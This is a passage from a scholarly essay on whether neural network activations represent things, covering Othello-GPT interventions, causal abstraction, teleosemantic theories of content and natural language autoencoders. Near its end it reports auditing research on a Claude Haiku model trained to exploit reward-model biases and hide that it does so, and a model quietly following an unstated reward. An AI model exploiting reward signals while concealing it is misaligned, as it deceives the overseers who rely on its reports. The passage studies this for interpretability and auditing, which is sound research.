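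Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why this wasn't enough. The activations might record only which moves had been played. A powerful probe could then learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from those moves, even if the network never did.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations:

1. They took an unfinished game and chose one tile to change, for example E6 from white to black.
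2. They adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps, each of which brought the probe's output closer to the changed board.
3. They let the next layer compute, then edited again, and continued to the last layer. This was necessary because each layer also draws on earlier activations that they had left alone.
4. They counted the legal moves on the changed board, took that number of the network's top predictions, and compared the two sets.

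They made this edit on 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the changed board without the edit, and 0.12 with it. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, one for the illegal move it includes and one for the legal move it leaves out, so 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

The experiment also included 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. These edits can't have worked just by making the activations resemble those from a different game, because no legal game leads to these boards. The network must be able to combine the states of individual tiles in ways that never occurred in training.

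The edits also made the network's internal board inaccurate. The input moves had not changed, but the network now predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when they were illegal in the actual game. This roughly meets Harding's condition about misrepresentation, although the researchers introduced the error themselves.

#### The linear account

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network stores the board in a linear form, based on whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had concluded that the form was nonlinear, but their probes classified discs by colour. The same direction corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for "black" can't use it. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were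 up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that used colours.

This also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer and got an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they used the "empty" vector to erase a disc, the average was 0.02. The edits worked only when they covered enough layers, perhaps because later layers could still use unedited information or reverse the edit, like the second unit in the network that takes the larger of h₁ and h₂.

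Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, of which the internal board is one. From about the middle of a game onwards, the network often settled on the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. A simpler rule might be enough late in a game, when most empty tiles may be legal. But editing the board in the second half of games still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

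#### Later studies

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later research as showing that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Given what Nanda and colleagues found about the end of the game, this probably describes the opening and middle better than the end. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and had similar internal features for it, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled boards. This suggests that the original result was not specific to one network, but it is mainly evidence about what information the models carry.

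*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the original finding with a story. While you are playing Othello, something outside keeps calling out moves, nearly all of them legal. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your game exactly. The caller may be using the seeds to keep track of the game, but the match alone doesn't show this, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the state it detects. To find out, you would have to move a seed and check whether the next call changed.

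#### A network without words for a board

Othello-GPT can't produce reports about its internal states. All 60 of its tokens stand for tiles, and its output is always a prediction about the next move. If its activations represent the board, their content can't come from reports, and researchers can't have relied on reports to discover it. This makes Othello-GPT better evidence for the constitution claim than blindsight, since blindsight patients could once report what they saw.

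If later layers use the board state, that would explain the effects of the edits without a further state about the board state. The experiments don't rule out such a second-order state, which the network might have without having words for it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise holds that a system can have representations without introspective access to them, and gives subconscious maps and feature detectors as standard examples.

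### When a change in behaviour is misleading

Changing a state can change behaviour even if the state represents nothing. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that someone uses to soak up spilled milk. Taking the map away affects the milk, but not because of the streets printed on it. For the map to represent the streets to its user, changes to what is printed must lead to corresponding changes in where she goes. If someone moves a bridge on the map, for example, she should walk to the wrong part of the river.

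This requirement also helps with edits that push activations outside their normal range. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Harding notes that such effects can grow with each further layer. The impossible Othello boards were well outside anything in the training games, but the network still predicted the right moves for them, which is hard to explain if the edits merely damaged its processing.

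A harder problem is that an edit can have exactly the predicted effect by a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues raised this in 2024, and adding a third unit to the small network shows how it can happen. The third unit is 0 on every input, but the output would respond to it if it ever changed:

y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂ + 2·h₃

The engineer now swaps values along the direction halfway between h₂ and h₃. She takes one input where z is 0 and the units are (0, 0, 0), and another where z is 1 and the units are (1, 1, 0). Swapping only the component along her direction changes the first input's units to (0, ½, ½). The output becomes 0 + 0 + 2·½ = 1, as if she had changed z. The reverse swap also works, so her interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, although she never changed h₁, the only unit the network normally uses. The swap works because it carries information from h₂,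 which doesn't affect the output, into h₃, which does affect the output but is normally 0.

Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can involve directions that make no difference to the output without being flawed. That is fair if the aim is to control the network. But the engineer in this example would be wrong to conclude that the network uses h₂, since h₂ affects the output only while she is intervening.

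*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing can happen without a dormant unit. It imagines a normal English model with one extra neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no connections to later layers. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. By joining the two, a researcher can make it look as if the model contains a rule that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". Real models probably don't have neurons with no outgoing connections, but they carry a lot of information they may not need. Distributed alignment search found such spurious features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition when Sutter, Yao and colleagues used it with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

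This is less of a worry for Othello-GPT because of how researchers found its directions. Distributed alignment search chooses a direction because swaps along it have the desired effect, by whatever route. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, without using the network's predictions. In the three-unit network, including h₃ would not help a probe read z, because h₃ is always 0. A probe's direction could still happen to overlap with one that affects the output, but a chance overlap is very unlikely to produce the right set of moves on many boards.

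### The triviality objection

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a simple way to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network. Without limits on the translation, showing that a network implements an algorithm in this sense would tell us nothing about the network.

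Roughly speaking, this is possible because the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. The proof assumes that different inputs give different activations, so a flexible enough translation can recover the input from its activation, compute B₁, and store it as a separate variable. After the researcher swaps that variable's value, the translation converts the result back into an activation that leads to the required output. The proof also assumes that such an activation exists for every output.

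In the experiments, one task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. With nonlinear translations, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on this task, although they had learned nothing. Control tasks detect a similar problem in powerful probes.

The proof doesn't work for linear translations, so one reply is to allow only those. The reasons for using linear probes on transformers also support this restriction. But networks don't have to store everything linearly, and researchers have trained small ones that store sequences of symbols nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear translations may miss what is there, and those who allow any translation will find whatever they are looking for. Linear translations can also mislead,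 as the spurious gender feature shows.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived translation, but such a claim may explain very little. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child who compares shapes and faces really uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. A contrived translation built around the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear translations to locate variables inside language models and could then better predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task.

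This reply seems right, though it implies that whether a model uses a state is a matter of degree. There is no exact point at which a translation becomes too complicated, but how complicated it needs to be is still informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues themselves found that simpler and simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as a model learned the sentence-completion task.

Othello-GPT does well by this standard. Nanda and colleagues needed only a linear probe to read the board state and an added vector to change it. The same kind of probe was no more than 37% accurate on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which could more plausibly have computed the board state itself. But when they edited the network's activations, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

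## What makes a state represent one thing and not another

An intervention can show that a network uses a state without showing what the state represents. Suppose an engineer studies an image network that a letting website uses to blur faces in photographs of flats. One feature is active on all 1,000 of her pictures of faces and on 30 of her 1,000 pictures of electrical sockets. When she forces it to 0, the network stops blurring. The obvious label for the feature is "face", which makes its activity on the 30 sockets a mistake. But she could also label it "face or one of those sockets", which would make the same activity correct.

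Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the rival content joins its alternatives with "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces it through a crude theory on which a state represents whatever always causes it. Joan sees a small fox and forms the kind of belief that cats usually cause in her. Since a fox caused it this time, the belief's content can't be "a cat is present" on this theory. It has to be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", so Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, so the theory leaves no room for a state to misrepresent anything.

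Measuring information doesn't help. For the engineer's 2,000 pictures, the information that the feature carries about whether a picture shows a face is

1 − (1,030/2,000) × H(30/1,030) ≈ 1 − 0.515 × 0.19 ≈ 0.90 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. About whether a picture shows a face or one of those 30 sockets, the feature carries 0.999 bits, which is all there is. So if she chose the property about which the feature carries the largest share of the available information, she would always choose the disjunction. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue, raises the same difficulty about a "horse" vector that is sometimes active when it shouldn't be. As in Baker and colleagues' example of the prism glasses, information alone gives no grounds for calling the state wrong.

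Neuroscientists have disagreed about whether a region on the underside of the brain is a face detector. In 1997 Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that it specialises in faces, since it responds more strongly to them than to other objects. Poldrack (2020) recounts in *The physics of representation* that Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also responds when car experts look at cars and when birdwatchers look at birds. They suggested that it distinguishes between similar members of any category the viewer knows well, which for nearly everyone includes faces. Researchers can separate two such hypotheses by testing cases where their predictions differ, although Poldrack warns that the right property may be one nobody has thought to test. More pictures won't help the engineer in the same way, because she can extend her second label to fit whatever she finds.

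### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

Many accounts rule out the second label by requiring that a representation can be wrong. The label "face or one of those sockets" allows some error, since the feature could later be active on a kettle. But if the engineer then added the kettle to the label, and was ready to do the same for every new exception, nothing could count as a mistake.

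The engineer can apply Harding's test for misrepresentation, which is to correct a state and see whether this corrects the output. She takes one of the 30 socket pictures and changes the activation to a value typical of other sockets. If the network stops blurring the socket, this is evidence that the original activation misrepresented it.

The test works only if she already knows which output is correct. Harding stipulates the network's task, partly to avoid the question of where tasks come from. A blurred socket is a mistake if the task is to blur faces. But if the task were to blur faces and those 30 sockets, the same edit would make the output worse, and the original activation would count as correct.

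Yetman argues that we don't need the misrepresentation condition to identify representations. Harding includes it on the grounds that correct representations explain a system's successes and incorrect ones explain its failures. But someone with an accurate map of Toronto will still get lost if she lines up the compass rose the wrong way, and a map that is accurate only about the highways will serve a driver well if he never leaves them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false.

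These examples weaken the link between accuracy and success, but they are weaker evidence that a representation need not be capable of error. The highway map misrepresents the side streets even if no driver ever finds out. On most views, knowledge involves a belief that could have been false.

Yetman's own conditions are close to Harding's other two, information and use, and they exclude some contents. For example, the map carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink to a driver who does nothing with that information. The face feature meets these conditions for faces. But the network blurs those 30 sockets as reliably as it blurs faces, so the feature also seems to meet them for "face or one of those sockets". The engineer can use the conditions to establish that the feature is a representation, but she needs something else to choose between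 the two contents.

### History

According to *teleosemantic* theories, a state's content depends on its function, and most of these theories derive functions from history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. A heart that stops still has this function, which is why we say it has failed. Similarly, when a state whose function is to indicate faces fails to do so, that failure is an error.

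Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning. On his view, learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates something, and indicating that thing then becomes the state's function. Suppose the website trained its network on photographs in which people had marked the faces. Activity on faces improved the network's score, which explains why the network has the feature. Any activity on sockets lowered the score. The feature therefore represents faces, and its responses to the 30 sockets are mistakes. Nicholas Shea's theory gives the same answer, because it bases content on the correlation that explains how the system performs a task that selection or learning has made stable. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is enough like natural selection for such theories to apply. They argue that both processes set a standard for what counts as working normally, even though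 mutations are random and training moves the weights towards a better score.

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's theory can't both give states definite contents and account realistically for error. Dretske at first required a state to correlate perfectly, during learning, with what it represents. When the feature is active on the engineer's pictures, the chance that a face is present is 1,000 in 1,030, or about 97%. If the training photographs also included misleading sockets, the feature never indicated faces in this strict sense. Dretske later accepted weaker correlations, but a state usually correlates this way with many things. Buckner's example is a state that causes a bird to feed. While the bird was learning, the state correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all of which predicted food.

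The face feature has a rival content, as the bird's specks did. Some sockets have two slots above a round hole, so perhaps the feature represents "two dark patches above a third". Unlike "face or one of those sockets", this content isn't an artificial disjunction, and the feature would represent all 30 sockets correctly if they had this design. Karen Neander might well favour this sort of content. She holds that the state that triggers a toad's hunting represents small, dark, moving things, because natural selection favoured toads that could detect them. History therefore gives a good reason to reject "face or one of those sockets", but it less clearly favours "face" over the pattern the network uses to recognise faces.

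Buckner proposes that a state represents whatever the system tends to track better over time as it responds to its prediction errors. If further learning would stop the feature responding to sockets, the feature already represents faces. This theory gives the system's assessment of its own states a larger role in determining content than Dretske's does, because the system must be able to detect its errors. But it can do this by comparing predicted input with actual input, which doesn't obviously require a belief about its own states, let alone a report. The theory is harder to apply to the website's network if its weights no longer change, because there is then no further learning to determine the content.

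### Use by later stages

Ruth Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of a signal from its *consumer*, which responds to it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These are good responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. On this account, a call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive, so the listeners' behaviour determines what the call means.

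In the image network, the consumer is the later processing that blurs part of the picture. Blurring is the right response to a face, but not to a socket or to just any three dark patches. On this account, the feature therefore represents a face rather than the pattern. Its content would be different if it were part of a cleaning robot that used it to decide what not to spray with water. Neither faces nor sockets should get wet, so the content might be "keep this dry". The errors would then be the 970 cases in which the feature is inactive on a socket.

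This account also needs a standard for the consumer's behaviour. For the monkeys, the standard is survival, but a network doesn't have to survive. A reply to the forum dialogue about horses suggests that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would show. But a prediction has content too, and something must determine that content. Similarly, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that a state in the middle of a network can inherit its content from its role in an algorithm, provided that the inputs and outputs already have content.

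### Structure

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks correspond to distances between places. The engineer could similarly examine how the feature relates to the network's other features. If its direction is close to those for "hair" and "hand" and far from those for "switch" and "cable", these relations fit faces better than sockets. The activations on the 30 sockets would then probably be errors, because a few odd activations hardly affect the overall match.

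The difficulty is that many different things can stand in the same relations. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the colour space, which gave each code a different name but kept the relations between the colours. GPT-3 did about as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

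This is good evidence that the model had learned how colours are related. But the model could attach those relations to the rotated colours as easily as to the real ones, so the relations alone don't make a particular position stand for red. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may leave open what a state refers to, and suggest combining it with other conditions.

### The purposes of designers and users

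Perhaps the feature's activations on sockets are errors simply because the website's operators want to blur faces. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. Each component's function is then whatever it does to help the system serve that purpose. The feature helps the website blur faces by indicating where they are, so it misrepresents a socket when it is active on one.

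A feature can have this function even if nobody knows the feature exists. Ancient Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, but they didn't know that theirs lasted because minerals in it formed plates that resisted cracking. According to the abstract, forming these plates was still the minerals' function, because that was how they contributed to what the builders wanted.

The abstract argues that this suits interpretability research, where people usually want to explain how a model does its present job, whatever its training rewarded. But it means the feature's content can change while the network stays the same. If an artist buys the network to find household objects that look like faces, activating on a socket becomes correct. The content of the state in Dennett's drinks machine changed in the same way when its owner moved it to Panama. If the website and the artist used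 copies of the network on the same day, the same activation would be a mistake in the website's copy and correct in the artist's.

Content of this kind is derived, since it comes from people's purposes, but it doesn't depend on what the network reports or on any attitude the network has towards its own states. Content is also independent of those reports and attitudes in the accounts based on training history, later use and structure, so all of these accounts are compatible with the constitution claim.

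### Whether a language model's states are about the world or about text

When a model learns only from text, what its states represent is ambiguous in another way. A direction that is active when a passage discusses Paris might represent the city, or only the fact that words such as "Seine" and "Louvre" are likely to appear nearby. In the model's training data, discussion of Paris and a high likelihood of such words nearly always go together.

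Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* defends the textual interpretation for an algorithm that gives each word a single vector. It applies the theory that consumers fix content and concludes that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. This is plausible because the algorithm is simple and its vectors are used to predict which words occur together. The states of a large language model have many more uses, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

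The argument for extending it to language models depends on *pre-training*, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token in existing text. It goes roughly like this:

1. A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing.
2. A state in a language model gets its function from what training selected it for.
3. Pre-training selects states only for predicting tokens.
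4. So the states of a pre-trained model represent facts about text, not the things that the text describes.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to see how pre-training could give a model functions directed at the world. Goldstein and Levinstein would reply that tracking the world may be how the model predicts tokens. Tracking some physics, for example, helps a model continue a physics textbook. Natural selection preserves hearts only because they help animals reproduce, but a heart's function is still to pump blood. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a language model.

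This is a good objection to the step from 3 to 4, but the probe results don't show that the states are about the world. Places that are near each other probably occur in similar texts, so a state that tracked only the texts could look much the same. It is more revealing to consider what pre-training would reward when the text is wrong. People often write that red makes bulls angry, but bulls react to the cape's movement. A model continuing such sentences will do better by tracking what people write than by tracking what bulls can see. Where people write accurately, pre-training rewards both. The difference matters less for Othello-GPT, because the list of moves determines the board.

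#### Contact with the world through other people

One might also doubt that a model trained on text has any connection with the things it seems to discuss. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts may seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

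Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned about it from others, some of whom had also only heard about it. The people who wrote a model's training text have dealt with the world or learned from people who have, so the model is at the end of a similar chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that sensory data would not solve the problem by itself. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people had ever seen, heard and done. Its words would be linked to images and movements, but something would still have to connect the recordings to the world.

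Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a causal chain is not enough, because a state needs a function to be capable of error. They accept that predicting tokens doesn't by itself give a state a suitable function, so they look to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. In one common method, the model gives several answers to a question and people rank them by standards such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give a model functions that involve the world.

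*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports this by distinguishing pre-training, which may produce sensible answers as a side effect, from fine-tuning, which tends to remove bad answers *because* they are bad. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and argues that selection for truthfulness can turn a model's representations into beliefs, since truth becomes part of their standard of correctness.

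#### Facts or what people believe

The people who rank a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think red makes bulls angry, training will penalise the model for saying otherwise. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that features in pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that a language model's history of selection is connected with the world through human raters.

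This argument seems to prove too much. A chemistry teacher can also reward only the answers she believes are right, and she sometimes marks a right answer wrong, but we don't conclude that her pupils are thinking about her beliefs rather than chemicals. Defenders of the argument could answer that a pupil can mix two chemicals and see what happens, whereas a model that learns only from text and ratings has no such correction. That difference is real, but it doesn't apply to all training. If a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass tests, the reward depends on what the programs do when they run, even if a person chose the tests.

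*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, another 2026 conference abstract, asks whether training selects a model's states for their relation to the world or only for their relation to human representations of it. The answer may differ between states in the same model. A state that training preserved because it predicted how programs run is much more plausibly about the facts than one preserved because it agreed with raters even when they were wrong. In the many cases where raters are right, we can't determine from the rewards alone why training preserved a state.

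The deployment-based account avoids this question. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever its training rewarded. A state that helps it answer by carrying information about grapefruits can therefore represent grapefruits. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* contrasts this with the approach of Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein, who derive functions from a system's causal history.

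### Whether a report could settle the content

Asking the model may not settle what the feature stands for. The website's network has no words, but suppose a model that handles both pictures and text has the same feature, and it tells the engineer that the feature stands for "a face". Even if the feature helped cause this answer, she still has to know what "face" means in the model's output. If the feature also makes the model call those 30 sockets faces, the model uses the word for exactly the same pictures that activate the feature. "Face or one of those sockets" then fits the model's use of the word as well as it fits the feature.

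She could say that "face" is an English word and means the same whoever produces it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a person who recites French sentences by sound without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything when recited this way is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs. They cite Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that a model's words can have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community. If this is right, the answer "a face" has a definite meaning but could still describe the feature falsely. If the model's words instead get their meanings from its internal states, any uncertainty about what those states represent extends to the words.

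*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a language model's outputs mean nothing because the model lacks the intentions that meaningful speech requires. It also argues that any implicit beliefs the model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. Even if a model's outputs do have meaning, its reports can't establish whether its states represent the world or only text. A model might say that it means the city of Paris and not the word "Paris", but people write sentences like that, so a model whose states were only about text could produce one too. The same problem arises if an engineer asks the model whether a feature that is active during tests means "this text is a test" or "I am being tested".

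The model's words can still be useful as behaviour. Suppose a quick caption labels a socket as a face, but when a researcher asks what is on the wall, the model's answer describes a socket that looks like a face. Some of the model's processing then distinguishes sockets from faces and corrects the caption, which is a reason to count the face feature's response to the socket as an error. This reason comes from the model's description of the wall, so it would be just as good if the model had never reported on its own states.

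## Translating activations into sentences

A probe produces a number and an intervention produces a change in behaviour, so the researcher has to supply the words for what a state represents. In several newer methods, a language model writes those words from the activation. The engineer could take the layer-six activation from her model, give it to a specially trained copy of the model, and get back "the sentence is a question", while the original model still answers "No" when she asks whether it keeps track of questions. This looks a lot like asking the model. If the copy's sentence is a self-report, it can't support the evidence claim, because anyone who uses it is relying on reports.

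### Questions about an activation

The simplest method needs no training. A researcher writes a prompt that asks for a description of an item, and puts an activation from another run in the item's place. The model then continues the prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that models can do this to some extent, but that training them for the task works much better.

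An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Its training examples include activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know from the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, in which it has to lead the user to a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the aim of the game and the word from the model's activations.

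A correct answer may not show what the activation represents, though. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. An oracle can also take cues from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, its response was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

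### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work mostly at the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Their method, which they published in May 2026, involves no questions. A *natural language autoencoder* translates an activation into English and the English back into an activation. It requires three copies of a language model:

1. The *target* is the model under study. Its weights stay fixed, and the researchers record an activation h at one of its layers.
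2. The *verbalizer* is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h in place of one token's input vector, and writes an explanation z of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z and computes a reconstruction, R(z).

The researchers train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to make the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction as small as possible:

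loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. If h̄ is the average activation,

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average activation, h̄, would give a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. For example, if guessing h̄ gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

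An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answers from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

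The main training then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer's reward depended on how closely the reconstruction matched the original activation, while the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's new explanations. The final FVE was 0.6–0.8.

The explanation affects the loss only through R(z), so gibberish would score as well as good English if the reconstructor produced the same vector from it. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations did become garbled while the FVE rose. The published autoencoders' explanations remain readable because training starts from readable summaries and penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The explanations don't seem to use a private code either, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

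The loss also doesn't require the English to be true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by changing the warm-start summaries for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is the same for every activation can't help to tell them apart. They then had Claude write summaries containing only false statements. One falsely said that an advert for a Latin American textile workshop traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. The autoencoder that started from these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary version.

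False details could vary with the text in a way the reconstructor learns to use, just as a clock that is always three hours slow carries as much information about the time as a correct one. Zhang and Turner also point out that even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, reached 0.67.

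### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing an explanation could predictably change the target's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results,

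Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation),

gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the original activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction of that activation's length. At half its length or more, "rabbit" disappeared and the model's lines usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded in only about half of the samples, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

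This shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had already planned "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might replace any other ending. The edit might also just make "mouse" more likely because the edited explanation contained that word.

Another experiment avoids this last problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. They conclude that the explanation captured the model's "latent belief". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply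 that the model may have reacted as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state has some effect on the choice, but it could be, for example, a representation of the instructions rather than a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### The auditing test

Researchers most want to use these translations to find things that a model hides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that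 it was doing so.

An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, questioned this version of Haiku to try to find the single cause of its odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. When the agent could search only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

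The gain over the other tools is large, although the agent still failed most of the time. It is less clear how much of the success came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so the invented study had already shaped its weights, and a slight hint in an activation might have let it fill in the rest from memory. Memory alone can't have been enough, because another autoencoder, trained on a later layer of the same model, often named particular biases but never mentioned reward models. The uncertainty hardly matters to an auditor, who finds the hidden motive either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the activation represents.

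### False claims

Explanations often include claims about the input text, which researchers can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check these claims for Opus 4.6. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of claims about the text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

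In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got worse results from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were contradicted by the text or had no support in it. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Despite their errors, the released autoencoders' explanations were very informative. A language model that read only these explanations could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

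A claim can be false of the text and still be true of the activation. If BERT represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb, a correct translation of that state will contain the word "verb", and a fact-checker who sees only the sentence will mark it wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation. But some errors are hard to excuse this way. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation contains three other names. Perhaps the activation represented only that somebody's real name was coming up, and the verbalizer made up the names.

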